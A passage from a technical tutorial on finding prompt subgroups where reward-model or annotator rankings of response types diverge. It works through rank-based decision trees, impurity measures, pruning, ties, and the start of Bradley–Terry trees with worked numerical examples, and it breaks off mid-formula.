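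An extreme way to get common items is to use single tokens. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks every possible one-token response to a prompt, but this method suits only prompts that a single word can answer.

### Keeping the original pairs

An analyst who already has human choices may prefer not to generate anything. Each row is then one comparison, and the analyst describes it by how responses A and B differ. For a countable feature $f$, such as the number of words or headings, *RSI Arena* (2026) follows Chatbot Arena in using

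$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}.$$

Dividing the difference in word count by the total gives 0.5 for responses of 300 and 100 words, but only 0.08 for responses of 1,300 and 1,100 words, although both pairs differ by 200 words. The analyst must decide which response is A without looking at the label. If A is always the winner, every row has the same outcome and there is no variation to explain.

Features that a program cannot count need a judge, such as a language model, to label them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to mark which response in each of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs better fitted each feature on a list. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) is an open-source toolkit that measures personality traits in existing response pairs, including those in MultiPref and PRISM.

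Features occur together in raw pairs, which makes their effects hard to separate. The sycophancy paper warns that its separate estimates for explicit and implicit agreement with the user may be unreliable because the two effects were correlated. Longer answers may also be more informative or better formatted. Reber and colleagues found much larger effects of length on reward models when they compared existing long and short responses directly than when they used double rewrites.

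A choice between two responses also doesn't show how an annotator values a quality that both share. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models and checked whether at least one expressed a given value. On average, 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Annotators with different values can appear to agree if the dataset lacks responses that express those values.

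| Approach | What it costs | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Same response types for every prompt | Generation and checking | Rewrites change other qualities, and types vary in meaning between prompts |
| Language models as items | Answers from every model, or very many votes | Ability mixed with style, and near-copies |
| Original pairs | Labelling the differences | Features that occur together, and responses that are too alike |

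Response types are the best choice for studying a reward model, since scoring new responses takes very little compute. For existing human choices, raw pairs are usually the only option. These pairs don't provide full rankings, so they require trees that fit a Bradley–Terry model in each leaf.

### Ranking within each prompt

Raw reward scores are not comparable across prompts, even with common items, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes no predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of any number of responses.

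Suppose that a reward model gives these scores to every coding prompt and every request for advice, and that a log of past responses contains the numbers shown:

| Prompts | Score, concise | Score, detailed | Concise responses | Detailed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Advice | 5 | 4 | 20 | 80 |

The concise response scores 1 point higher on every prompt. But pooled across prompts, the concise responses average (80 × 1 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 1.8, and the detailed ones average 3.2. The detailed average is 1.4 points higher because most of the detailed responses answer requests for advice, where all scores are high. Subtracting 4 from every advice score changes no predicted preference, but the averages become 1 for concise responses and 0 for detailed ones, which reverses their order.

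A complete table, with both types on every prompt, removes this error because each prompt's constant then raises both averages equally. Raw rewards can still produce misleading splits in an ordinary regression tree, which divides the data to reduce the variance of the outcome. The four scores 0, 1, 4 and 5 have a variance of 4.25, and splitting coding from advice cuts it to 0.25 in each group. The tree would therefore show a strong split between two groups with identical rankings.

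The constants are large in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, but almost none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. The constants can also look like bias, because the same response may score lower when only the demographic wording of the prompt changes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry training does not fix a common scale for the two prompts. A change in how the model ranks several responses would be better evidence of bias.

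However, prompt-level differences in raw scores can indicate which prompts have good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score first, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. These differences matter for filtering a dataset, but they don't affect which response type ranks first.

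### Ranking attributes by their effect on a preference

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) rank attributes, which gives them a common set of items across existing pairs. They use 15 attributes: avoidance of a direct answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (whether the response involves private information) and verbosity. To make the list, they asked GPT-4o what might explain the preferences in their test data, grouped similar answers and compared the result with attributes in earlier work.

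The method starts with a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_+$ and $y_-$, where the reward model prefers $y_+$. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in a response and edits the text around them to make $y_+$ worse or $y_-$ better in that respect. The reward model scores each edited response against the unedited version of the other response. If the preference reverses, the edit is a counterfactual, which suggests that the attribute matters to this preference. Otherwise, the edit is a semifactual.

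Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models, called v1, v2 and pythia, using HelpSteer2 and the harmlessness and helpfulness halves of HH-RLHF. The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of harmlessness comparisons, 80% of helpfulness comparisons and 33% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Two ways of editing responses without attributes found counterfactuals for both in at most 26% of comparisons.

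To get a global ranking, they drew 500 comparisons from each dataset and kept those on which the three reward models agreed. They then ordered the attributes by preference flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the edit reversed the preference. They compared the models' rankings by Kendall's correlation, which rescales the Kendall distance $D$ to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. For 15 items without ties there are 105 pairs, so

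$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2D}{105}.$$

| Models | Harmless, $y_+$ | Harmless, $y_-$ | Helpful, $y_+$ | Helpful, $y_-$ | HelpSteer2, $y_+$ | HelpSteer2, $y_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| v1 and pythia | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| v2 and pythia | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

A correlation of 0.79 means that about 11 of the 105 pairs are in opposite order, and 0.10 means about 47. Both low values involve v2 on harmlessness data, and v2 was the only one of the three trained on it. Edits that made v2's preferred response more harmful often reversed its preference.

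Each comparison also has a local ranking of the attributes, based on how far the edit for each one moved the reward against the original preference. All the scores in a local ranking belong to one prompt, so the constant cancels. The researchers calculated $\tau$ between each local ranking and the global one and treated the comparisons with the highest values as typical of the reward model. In an example chosen to represent both v1 and v2, both models preferred a response that declined to give out information about the owner of a phone number. Edits for appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness and informativeness reversed v1's preference, but only those for sensitivity and informativeness reversed v2's, which suggests that v2 relied more on privacy.

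The most relevant comparisons for a subgroup search are those with the lowest $\tau$, where the local ranking differs most from the global one. Jiang and colleagues did not analyse these. A single low value is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of 15 items have a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 in 95% of cases, and each local ranking is based on one edit per attribute. But if low values cluster on prompts about one topic, that topic may define a subgroup. Rankings for $y_+$ and $y_-$ should be kept separate, because their correlation within a single model was only 0.03 to 0.49.

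The researchers did expand one example into a defined set of cases. After v2's reward rose when an edit inserted "the hell" into a polite question to the user, they collected 110 similar responses to harmful or sensitive prompts. Pythia preferred the rude version in 75% of cases, v2 in 56% and v1 in 51%, while two larger reward models did so in 30% and 15%.

The method depends on GPT-4o's edits. Each of the 15 attributes gets one rewrite, so the general effects of rewriting should largely cancel in the ranking. However, an edit meant to reduce clarity may also reduce coherence or helpfulness.

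### Descriptors and who assigns them

Descriptors are the recorded features that may define a subgroup. The most reliable are those a program can measure, such as prompt length or whether the prompt contains code. Others come with the dataset. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), Arena votes include a time, a language and a task category, but not the voter's identity. No method can therefore use them to find groups of voters who disagree.

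Annotators usually report their own age, country or education. They can also state what they value in an answer, but this may differ from what they choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that people's ratings reward qualities other than those they are asked to judge, and describes the relation between stated priorities and actual ratings as an open question. "Says that brevity matters" is therefore a legitimate descriptor, but it doesn't show that the annotator prefers short answers.

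Topic and intent usually need a human or a language model to read the prompt. A user who writes "be brief" has stated an intent, whereas deciding that someone is in a hurry takes interpretation. (Sparse autoencoders, which extract recurring patterns from a model's internal activity, can supply features that nobody chose in advance.)

A descriptor must not depend on the preference label. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, showed GPT-4o a prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice, and asked which features had probably led to that choice. The features cover five dimensions, including style and tone, with five options for each. This method suits their aim of training a language model on varied preferences, but it would be circular in a subgroup search, because "pairs chosen for conciseness" will favour concise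 answers by construction. They also trained a classifier to predict the features from the prompt alone, which removes the direct circularity, but they acknowledge that its predictions can be inaccurate.

Labelling errors blur a subgroup by mixing in cases that do not belong. Take again the 1,000 prompts of which 100 come from hurried users, with annotators choosing the concise answer on 80% of the hurried prompts and 30% of the rest. If a fraction $\pi$ of the prompts labelled "hurried" really are, the share of concise choices among them is

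$$0.8\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi),$$

assuming that the errors are unrelated to preference. A labeller that catches 80 of the hurried prompts and wrongly includes 90 others has $\pi = 0.47$, and the share falls from 80% to 54%. With 135 wrong inclusions it is 49%, and the reversal has disappeared. Rare conditions suffer most. If 1% of prompts meet a condition and the labeller is right 90% of the time on both kinds, only 8% of the prompts it selects really meet the condition.

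Systematic labelling errors can also create a false subgroup. If a labeller mistakes short prompts for hurried ones, a finding about short prompts will be reported as one about hurried prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that using labels from language models carried a 31% risk of a wrong statistical conclusion even with the largest models tested, and a 50% risk with small ones. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed. Newer models may do better, but an analyst should still check a random sample of labels by hand, including some prompts that the labeller did not mark as having the feature.

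If nobody recorded whether users were in a hurry, a tree cannot split on it. The 100 prompts from hurried users stay scattered among the others, where they raise the impurity a little. At best, the tree splits on a substitute, such as whether a prompt is under ten words, which groups some of the hurried users with many who are not. Adding more features reduces the risk of missing a subgroup this way, but it also increases the chance of a false discovery.

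### The finished table

The invented rows below show what the data might look like in a study of a reward model with three response types: detailed (D), concise (C) and refusal (R). The length ratio is the length of the detailed answer divided by the length of the concise one.

| Prompt | Topic | Language | Hurried | Length ratio | Scores (D, C, R) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | health | English | no | 9 | 2.1, 1.4, −3.0 | D, C, R |
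| Meeting in two minutes, what is GDP? | economics | English | yes | 8 | 4.0, 5.2, 0.3 | C, D, R |
| ¿Cómo funciona una hipoteca? | finance | Spanish | no | 7 | −1.2, −0.5, −4.1 | C, D, R |
| How do I pick my neighbour's lock? | crime | English | no | 3 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.7 | R, C, D |

The tree can split on any column from topic to length ratio, and the last column is the outcome it predicts. The detailed answer about GDP scores higher than the one about vaccines but ranks lower among its own alternatives. The Spanish question about mortgages has only negative scores but the same ranking as the hurried question. In a study of people, each row would hold one annotator's ranking for one prompt, with columns for the annotator's age, country and other recorded attributes.

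## Growing a tree with a rank-based impurity measure

Once every prompt has a ranking of the same response types and a row of descriptors, an analyst can use a decision tree to look for conditions that separate prompts with different rankings. The algorithm splits the prompts by one descriptor and then splits each part again, so every leaf has a readable condition, such as "short prompts that are not about code". Statisticians developed these trees for surveys in which people rank political goals or the features of a job. An analyst can apply them to a language reward model by treating prompts as the respondents and response types as the items ranked, though no published study appears to have done so.

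### Impurity as disagreement over pairs

For each pair of response types $i$ and $j$, let $p_{ij}$ be the share of rankings in a part $C$ of the data that put $i$ above $j$. The impurity of $C$ is

$$I(C) = \sum_{i<j} p_{ij}\,(1-p_{ij}).$$

A pair of response types adds 0 to the impurity if all the rankings agree on its order and 0.25 if they are evenly divided. The maximum is therefore 0.75 for three response types (3 pairs) and 3.75 for six (15 pairs).

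*Ranking Median Regression* (Clémençon, Korba and Sibony, 2017) uses this measure to grow its consensus ranking tree, CRIT. The measure equals half the expected Kendall distance between two rankings drawn independently at random from $C$. The two rankings order $i$ and $j$ differently with probability $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}) + (1-p_{ij})p_{ij} = 2p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, and summing over all pairs gives an expected distance of $2I(C)$.

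The impurity also limits how far the rankings can be from their consensus. If $L(C)$ is the average Kendall distance from the rankings in $C$ to their consensus ranking, then

$$I(C) \le L(C) \le 2\,I(C).$$

The lower bound holds because, whichever way the consensus orders a pair, at least a share $\min(p_{ij}, 1-p_{ij})$ of the rankings disagrees with it, and this share is never less than $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$. The upper bound holds because a ranking drawn at random from $C$ has an expected average distance of $2I(C)$ to the rankings in $C$, and the consensus has an average distance no larger than that. Low impurity therefore guarantees that a single ranking describes the part well, so the algorithm does not have to compute a consensus for every split it tries. This saves little time with three response types but a lot with long lists.

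Yu, Wan and Lee, in *Analyzing Ranking Data Using Decision Tree*, had earlier proposed the same measure on a different scale. Ordinary classification trees often use the Gini index, which for a choice between two options is $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$. Yu and colleagues average this over all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of $m$ items, so their pairwise Gini measure is

$$G(C) = \frac{4}{m(m-1)}\,I(C).$$

For three response types, $G$ is two thirds of $I$. The factor is the same in every part of the data, so both measures lead to the same splits. (Clémençon and colleagues print 8 in place of 4, which fits a formula in their paper that has an extra factor of a half.)

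### From the root to the leaves

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Calculate the impurity of the whole dataset, which is the root of the tree.
2. Try every way of dividing the data in two by a single descriptor.
3. For each candidate split, average the impurity of the two parts, weighted by size. Keep the split that lowers the impurity most. The reduction is the gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside each part until the parts are too small, the gains are negligible or the tree has reached a set depth.
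5. Prune the tree by merging leaves whose separation achieved little.
6. Give each remaining leaf its consensus ranking.

Suppose that a reward model ranks 100 prompts. Its order is "detailed, concise, refusal" on 60 of them and "concise, detailed, refusal" on 40. Refusal always comes last, so the two pairs that include it add nothing. Detailed beats concise on 60% of prompts, so the impurity at the root is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The analyst has recorded three descriptors, and each cell below gives the number of prompts with detailed first and the number with concise first:

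| Condition | Prompts that meet it | Other prompts | Weighted impurity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 words | 15 and 35 | 45 and 5 | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| About code | 30 and 0 | 30 and 40 | 0.171 | 0.069 |
| In Spanish | 10 and 10 | 50 and 30 | 0.238 | 0.003 |

The algorithm splits on prompt length. The first leaf contains the 50 longer prompts, with an impurity of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the second contains the 50 shorter ones, with an impurity of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average impurity is 0.15 and the gain is 0.09.

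Step 4 may then divide the short prompts. Suppose 12 of them are about code, and the reward model puts the detailed answer first on all 12. On the other 38, it puts the detailed answer first on 3 and the concise answer first on 35. Separating the code prompts from the rest lowers the weighted impurity of the whole tree from 0.15 to 0.073. The reward model puts the concise answer first on 92% of prompts that meet the condition "short and not about code", compared with 70% of all short prompts.

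Further splits of the same data can never raise the weighted impurity, so an algorithm with no stopping rule would continue until every leaf was pure, and many leaves would then contain a single prompt. Pruning corrects this. Clémençon and colleagues grow a large tree, merge leaves one pair at a time, starting with the merger that raises the impurity least, and then choose the tree with the lowest value of

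$$\text{weighted impurity} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

The example has a weighted impurity of 0.24 with one leaf, 0.15 with two and 0.073 with three. A penalty $\lambda$ of 0.05 keeps all three leaves, 0.08 keeps two, and 0.1 keeps only the root. The analyst usually sets the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly growing the tree on most of the data and measuring its error on the rest. Yu and colleagues use ten such rounds and then choose the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

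For the last step, a computer can try every order of a short list. For longer lists, Clémençon and colleagues follow the majority on every pair if the majorities form no cycle, and otherwise order the items by average rank. Yu and colleagues also consider labelling a leaf with its most frequent ranking, but this can mislead. If a leaf has four rankings of "detailed, concise, refusal", three of "concise, refusal, detailed" and three of "refusal, concise, detailed", the most frequent ranking puts the detailed answer first, although six of the ten put it last. The consensus is "concise, refusal, detailed". For exploring data, Yu and colleagues suggest examining each leaf's pairwise shares or most frequent rankings, which also show how divided the leaf is.

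### A pure leaf can agree with the aggregate

After the first split of the 100 prompts, the leaf of longer prompts has the lower impurity, but its consensus matches the aggregate ranking. Only the leaf of short prompts reverses that ranking, with concise beating detailed by 35 to 15. A separate test is needed to check whether a result from such a small leaf reflects more than chance. An analyst who looked for subgroups by listing the purest leaves would start with the longer prompts, which agree with the aggregate. In the larger tree, short prompts about code have an impurity of 0 and also show no divergence from the aggregate ranking.

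The rankings in a low-impurity leaf agree with each other, but they may also agree with the aggregate, so each leaf needs a second score for its divergence. The simplest is the Kendall distance between the leaf's consensus and the aggregate ranking, which is 0 for the longer prompts and 1 for the short ones. This score is coarse, because a leaf in which concise won only 51% of the time would also get 1. A finer score is the average distance of the leaf's rankings from the aggregate ranking minus their average distance from the leaf's own consensus. For the short prompts, this is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a leaf with a 51% majority would get only 0.02. The analyst can then list the leaves by this score and their size.

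The survey that Yu and colleagues analysed shows the same thing in real data. In 1993, 5,737 people in West Germany, East Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland chose the most important and second most important of four goals for their government: maintaining order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. The final tree had 12 leaves. Averaging the goals' mean ranks over the leaves, weighted by size, gives an aggregate ranking of "order, say, prices, speech". For three of the leaves, the published figures yield the following:

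| Leaf | People | Ranking by mean rank | Pairs reversed | Impurity (maximum 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poles aged 59 or over | 402 | order, prices, say, speech | 1 | 1.04 |
| East Germans aged 53 or over | 412 | order, say, prices, speech | 0 | 1.15 |
| Poles under 59 with up to 13 years of education | 943 | prices, order, say, speech | 2 | 1.23 |

The older East Germans agreed with each other more than the younger Poles did, but their ranking was the same as the overall ranking. The largest divergence was in a leaf of 233 West Germans under 53 with at least 11 years of education. They ranked the goals "say, speech, order, prices", which reverses three of the six pairs in the overall ranking.

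Using the distance to the consensus, $L$, as the impurity would build divergence into the splitting rule, because a split would have a gain only if the consensus in one of the parts differed from the consensus before the split. However, useful first splits often leave the consensus unchanged. Suppose that detailed beats concise on 80 prompts out of 100, and a split produces one part with 50 wins for detailed and none for concise, and another with 30 and 20. The average distance to the consensus is 0.2 before and after, so the split has no gain under this rule. The pairwise impurity falls from 0.16 to 0.12, and the next split can be used to look for a reversal in the second part, which contains all 20 wins for concise.

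### Treating each ranking as a category

Yu and colleagues also define top-$k$ measures, which use only the first $k$ places of each ranking. If $q_r$ is the share of rankings whose first $k$ items are exactly the list $r$, in that order, the top-$k$ Gini measure is

$$T_k = 1 - \sum_r q_r^2.$$

The shares $q_r$ add up to 1, as in an ordinary classification problem, so existing tree software can handle them. With $k = 1$, the measure depends only on which item ranks first. This suits a study of rejection sampling, where developers keep only the highest-scoring response.

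When $k$ covers the whole list, the measure treats every ranking as a separate category, so swapping the last two items counts as much as reversing the whole list. Yu and colleagues demonstrate this with two ways of splitting 32 rankings of three items. The first split keeps similar rankings together, with 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 on one side and 2, 1, 3 and 2, 3, 1 on the other. The second puts 1, 3, 2 on the same side as its exact reverse, 2, 3, 1. Both splits divide the remaining rankings evenly. The top-3 measure gives both splits a gain of 0.098, while the pairwise Gini measure gives 0.098 to the first and only 0.033 to the second.

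The two measures also differed in a simulation of 100 small datasets. Each dataset had 40 rankings of three items and two features to split on, one of which was the correct first split. The pairwise measure selected the correct feature every time, while the top-3 measure selected the wrong one in 19 datasets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, since the pairwise measure requires estimating only three shares and the top-3 measure requires five.

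On the political survey, however, the choice of measure hardly mattered. Over 50 repetitions, Yu and colleagues grew trees on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%, using pairwise and top-2 versions of both the Gini measure and entropy, another common impurity measure. They scored the trees by AUROC, averaged over the six pairs of goals. For each pair, AUROC is the chance that someone who prefers the first goal gets a higher predicted probability of preferring it than someone who prefers the second. Three of the measures averaged 0.619 and the top-2 Gini measure averaged 0.614, with standard errors of about 0.006. All four trees first separated Poland from the other countries and then split on age. A pairwise measure is therefore the safer choice for a few hundred prompts, but with thousands, the descriptors probably matter more than the measure.

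A newer tree method, COAST, uses the same impurity without descriptors (Clémençon and Irurozki, 2026, *Beyond Kemeny Medians*). It splits rankings by whether they put one given item above another. On the 100 prompts, it would separate the 60 rankings with detailed first from the 40 with concise first, and both leaves would be pure. An analyst could not learn from this split which prompts produce the second ranking, but could use COAST to estimate how many distinct kinds of ranking a dataset contains. In a simulation with eight clusters of rankings over 50 items, the impurity fell steeply and then levelled off at the right number of groups. An analyst could run COAST first to see whether there is any structure for descriptors to explain.

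### How well consensus trees recover known groups

Clémençon and colleagues tested CRIT on simulated data in which they knew the true groups. They divided the space of two features into six regions, gave each region its own ranking, and generated datasets of 1,000 rankings, with or without random noise. They compared CRIT with a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the consensus of the five most similar cases, and with a baseline that forms six clusters and fits a ranking model to each. The table gives the average Kendall distance between predicted and actual rankings of five items on test data, for two numerical features. The maximum distance is 10.

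| Data | CRIT | Nearest neighbours | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| Some noise | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| More noise | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.87 |

The researchers ran nine such comparisons at each noise level, varying the number of items (three, five or eight) and the kind of feature. Nearest neighbours had lower error than CRIT in eight of the nine without noise, but CRIT had lower error in eight of the nine with the most noise. Even without noise, CRIT's error did not reach zero, although its trees were deep enough to have eight leaves and there were only six regions. Choosing the best split at each step does not always recover the true groups, and a minimum leaf size can prevent the algorithm from isolating a small region.

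Another test used 18,544 responses to the US General Social Survey, collected between 1973 and 2014, in which people ranked five aspects of a job, such as high income, short hours and meaningful work. CRIT split first on occupation, then on race, and lower down mostly on education. Its predictions had an average distance of 2.76 from people's actual rankings, compared with 3.24 for nearest neighbours and an expected 5 for random guessing. The paper does not give the average distance for predicting a single consensus ranking for everyone, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the subgroups.

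A reward model normally gives the same score to the same text every time, whereas survey respondents' answers vary for reasons that no survey records. Any impurity left in a leaf must therefore come from differences between prompts that the descriptors miss, or from peculiarities of the responses written for them. Generating several responses of each type for the same prompt would help distinguish these causes. If the ranking changes between versions, the wording of the responses is at least part of the cause.

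### Depth, leaf size and rare subgroups

The gain from a split has a simple form. If the two parts contain shares $w$ and $1-w$ of the data, and $p_{ij}$ and $p'_{ij}$ are the pairwise shares in each, then

$$\text{gain} = w(1-w)\sum_{i<j}\big(p_{ij}-p'_{ij}\big)^2.$$

For the split on length, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.09, as before. The gain depends on how much the two parts differ, and the factor $w(1-w)$ shrinks it when one part is small.

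This puts rare subgroups at a disadvantage. Suppose that detailed beats concise on 76% of prompts overall. One candidate split isolates the 2% of prompts on which concise always wins. Another divides the data into halves in which detailed wins 87% and 65% of the time. The first gain is 0.0118 and the second is 0.0121, so the algorithm chooses the even division, although detailed still wins in both halves. A later split may still isolate the small subgroup, which makes up a larger share of a smaller node.

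Common settings can then prevent the tree from isolating a small subgroup. In their simulations, Clémençon and colleagues required every leaf to hold at least 10% of the training data. Extraction requests made up 1.9% of the prompts for InstructGPT, so no leaf of that size could consist only of them. Yu and colleagues stop dividing a part once it falls below 10% of the data, which allows smaller leaves but no further splits inside them. *Classification and Clustering of Preference Rankings* (D'Ambrosio, 2025), the manual for an R package that grows such trees, gives the same 10% as a default, along with a minimum gain of 0.01 on the package's own scale. On the scale used here, a minimum of 0.01 would exclude any subgroup of 1% of the prompts, even one that completely reversed an otherwise unanimous preference. These settings make sense for prediction, where a rare group adds little to the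 average error. An analyst looking for divergences should base the minimum leaf size on the smallest subgroup that matters and collect enough prompts to fill a leaf of that size.

Depth has a similar trade-off. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so 1,000 prompts average at least 125 per leaf, and each leaf's condition has at most three parts. A tree of depth 5 can have 32 leaves, with an average of 31 prompts each, and a condition with five parts is hard to interpret or act on.

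A deeper tree can still miss subgroups because the algorithm examines one descriptor at a time. Suppose the reward model ranks the concise answer first on short prompts about code and long prompts about anything else, and the detailed answer first on all others. If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, splitting on length or topic alone gives no gain, so the algorithm may stop at the root. A tree can also break up a subgroup. If it splits on length first, prompts in Spanish end up in at least two leaves, each of which may be too small to draw attention.

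The algorithm favors descriptors with many unordered categories. It can cut a numerical descriptor with $F$ different values in $F-1$ places, but it can divide $c$ unordered categories in $2^{c-1}-1$ ways. A yes-or-no descriptor has one possible split, ten topics have 511, and twenty have 524,287. With so many possible splits, some will look good by luck. Merging rare topics before growing the tree reduces this bias.

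Trees are also unstable, as both groups of researchers warn, because a small change in the data can alter an early split and everything below it. Clémençon and colleagues suggest growing many trees on random resamples of the data and taking the consensus of their predictions. This may improve prediction, but it no longer gives a single set of readable leaves. Counting how often the same condition recurs across the resamples is more useful for finding subgroups. Adding up the gains from all the splits on a descriptor also measures its importance, and this measure is likely to be steadier than any one tree.

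### Trees that imitate or replace a reward model

Researchers have also used decision trees with reward models in other ways that can produce similar-looking results. In a 2025 post for the open-source project RLHFlow, Li trained trees to predict which of two HelpSteer2 responses a person or language model would choose. The trees split on differences between the responses' human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The trees for human annotators and GPT-4o both split first on helpfulness and then on correctness. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B split first on verbosity, which suggests that this model gave more weight to length than people did.

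A tree of this kind describes how one judge chooses in general. For example, a leaf may hold pairs where the first response is much more helpful, and the judge nearly always picks that response. Such a leaf doesn't show a divergence from the aggregate, because the same rule applies throughout the data. To find subgroups, the tree has to predict the ranking of shared response types and split on descriptors of the prompt. The same algorithm can grow both kinds of tree. With only two response types, the impurity is $p(1-p)$, half the ordinary Gini index, so any standard classification tree works.

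Li also built a reward model in which a language model predicts the five ratings for each response and a tree of depth 3 turns the differences in ratings into a preference. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the version based on Gemma-2-27B scored 95.4, compared with 94.3 for the reward model it started from.

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) goes further and uses a tree as the entire reward function in simple games and control tasks. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole while staying on its track. The training preferences depended on both the pole's angle and the cart's position, but the tree learned a clear rule only for the angle. In the training data, the pole had usually fallen long before the cart could leave the track. The researchers could spot the missing rule by inspecting the tree,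 which would have been much harder with a neural network. Like Li's trees, this one makes a reward function easier to understand, but it is not designed to find kinds of input where the ranking differs from the aggregate.

### Ties and incomplete rankings

Reward scores are rarely equal, but many are close, and the Kendall distance counts a swap between two items with close scores as much as any other swap. To keep such pairs from adding noise, an analyst can treat score gaps below a chosen threshold as ties. Human rankings also contain ties, either because the form allows them or because people rank only their favourites.

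One way to include ties in the pairwise shares is to count each tie as half a win for each item, but this can inflate the impurity. If detailed and concise tie on every prompt in a leaf, the share is 0.5 and the pair adds the maximum of 0.25 to the impurity, even though the rankings are identical.

A tree based on the Kemeny distance avoids this error. For each pair of items, the distance adds 2 if two rankings put them in opposite order, 1 if only one of the rankings has them tied, and 0 if the rankings agree, including when both have a tie. Without ties, it is twice the Kendall distance. *A Recursive Partitioning Method for the Prediction of Preference Rankings Based Upon Kemeny Distances* (D'Ambrosio and Heiser, 2016) combines this distance with the usual steps of growing and pruning a tree. The method accepts any pattern of ties and makes no assumption about how the rankings are distributed.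 D'Ambrosio's software assigns each leaf the ranking with the smallest total Kemeny distance to the rankings in it. That ranking may contain ties, which is reasonable for a leaf where the reward model scores two response types about equally. *Classification trees for preference data* (Sciandra and Plaia) proposes a weighted Kemeny distance as the impurity measure, so that some disagreements can count more than others.

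The right way to handle incomplete rankings depends on why items are missing. One of D'Ambrosio's examples is an Irish election poll of about 1,100 people, many of whom named only some of the candidates. The software treats the unnamed candidates as tied for last place. This makes sense for voters who could have named anyone, but if an annotator saw only three of six response types, putting the other three last would record preferences the annotator never expressed. Calculating each pairwise share only from rankings that include both items would be better, but the shares would then come from different sets of prompts, so a split may reflect which responses people saw rather than what they preferred.

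CRIT requires complete rankings, and Clémençon and colleagues leave incomplete ones to future work. Yu and colleagues considered replacing their tree with six separate classification problems, one for each pair of goals. This would have wasted much of the data, because each person had named only two goals, which left many pairs tied. "More say" tied with "free speech" in 61.6% of responses, and "prices" tied with "free speech" in 71.5%. Most preference datasets for language models contain even less information, with a single comparison per row, so a tree for them needs a Bradley–Terry model in each leaf.

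## Growing a tree on pairwise comparisons with Bradley–Terry models

When each row of the data holds only one or a few comparisons, an analyst can still grow a tree by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turns wins and losses into scores, in each part of the data. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, developed the method for psychology experiments. It has four steps:

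1. Fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons in the current part of the data, starting with the whole dataset.
2. For each descriptor, test whether the model is stable, meaning that the same parameters fit rows with different values of the descriptor.
3. If any test is significant after correction for the number of descriptors, split on the descriptor with the smallest p-value. Choose the cut for which two separate models, one on each side, make the observed choices most likely.
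4. Repeat inside each part until no test is significant or the part is too small.

A row is one person with all of that person's comparisons if the descriptors concern people, and one prompt if they concern prompts.

### The stability test

The test uses each row's contribution to what statisticians call the score, the slope of the log-likelihood (unrelated to a reward score). For a comparison between items $i$ and $j$, the contribution for $i$ is

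$$s_i = y - p_{ij},$$

where $y$ is 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost, and $p_{ij}$ is the model's predicted chance of a win. Added up over a row, this is the item's actual number of wins minus the predicted number. The contributions of all rows sum to zero, because fitting the model makes predicted and observed wins equal for every item. If one set of parameters fits everyone, they should also sum to roughly zero within any group that a descriptor picks out.

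In the earlier example, annotators chose the detailed answer on 650 of 1,000 prompts but on only 20 of the 100 from hurried users. The fitted model predicts 65% everywhere, so each win for the detailed answer contributes 0.35 and each loss −0.65. The hurried prompts sum to 20 × 0.35 − 80 × 0.65 = −45, and the others to +45. For a descriptor with separate categories, the test statistic is

$$S = \sum_g \frac{T_g^2}{n_g\,v},$$

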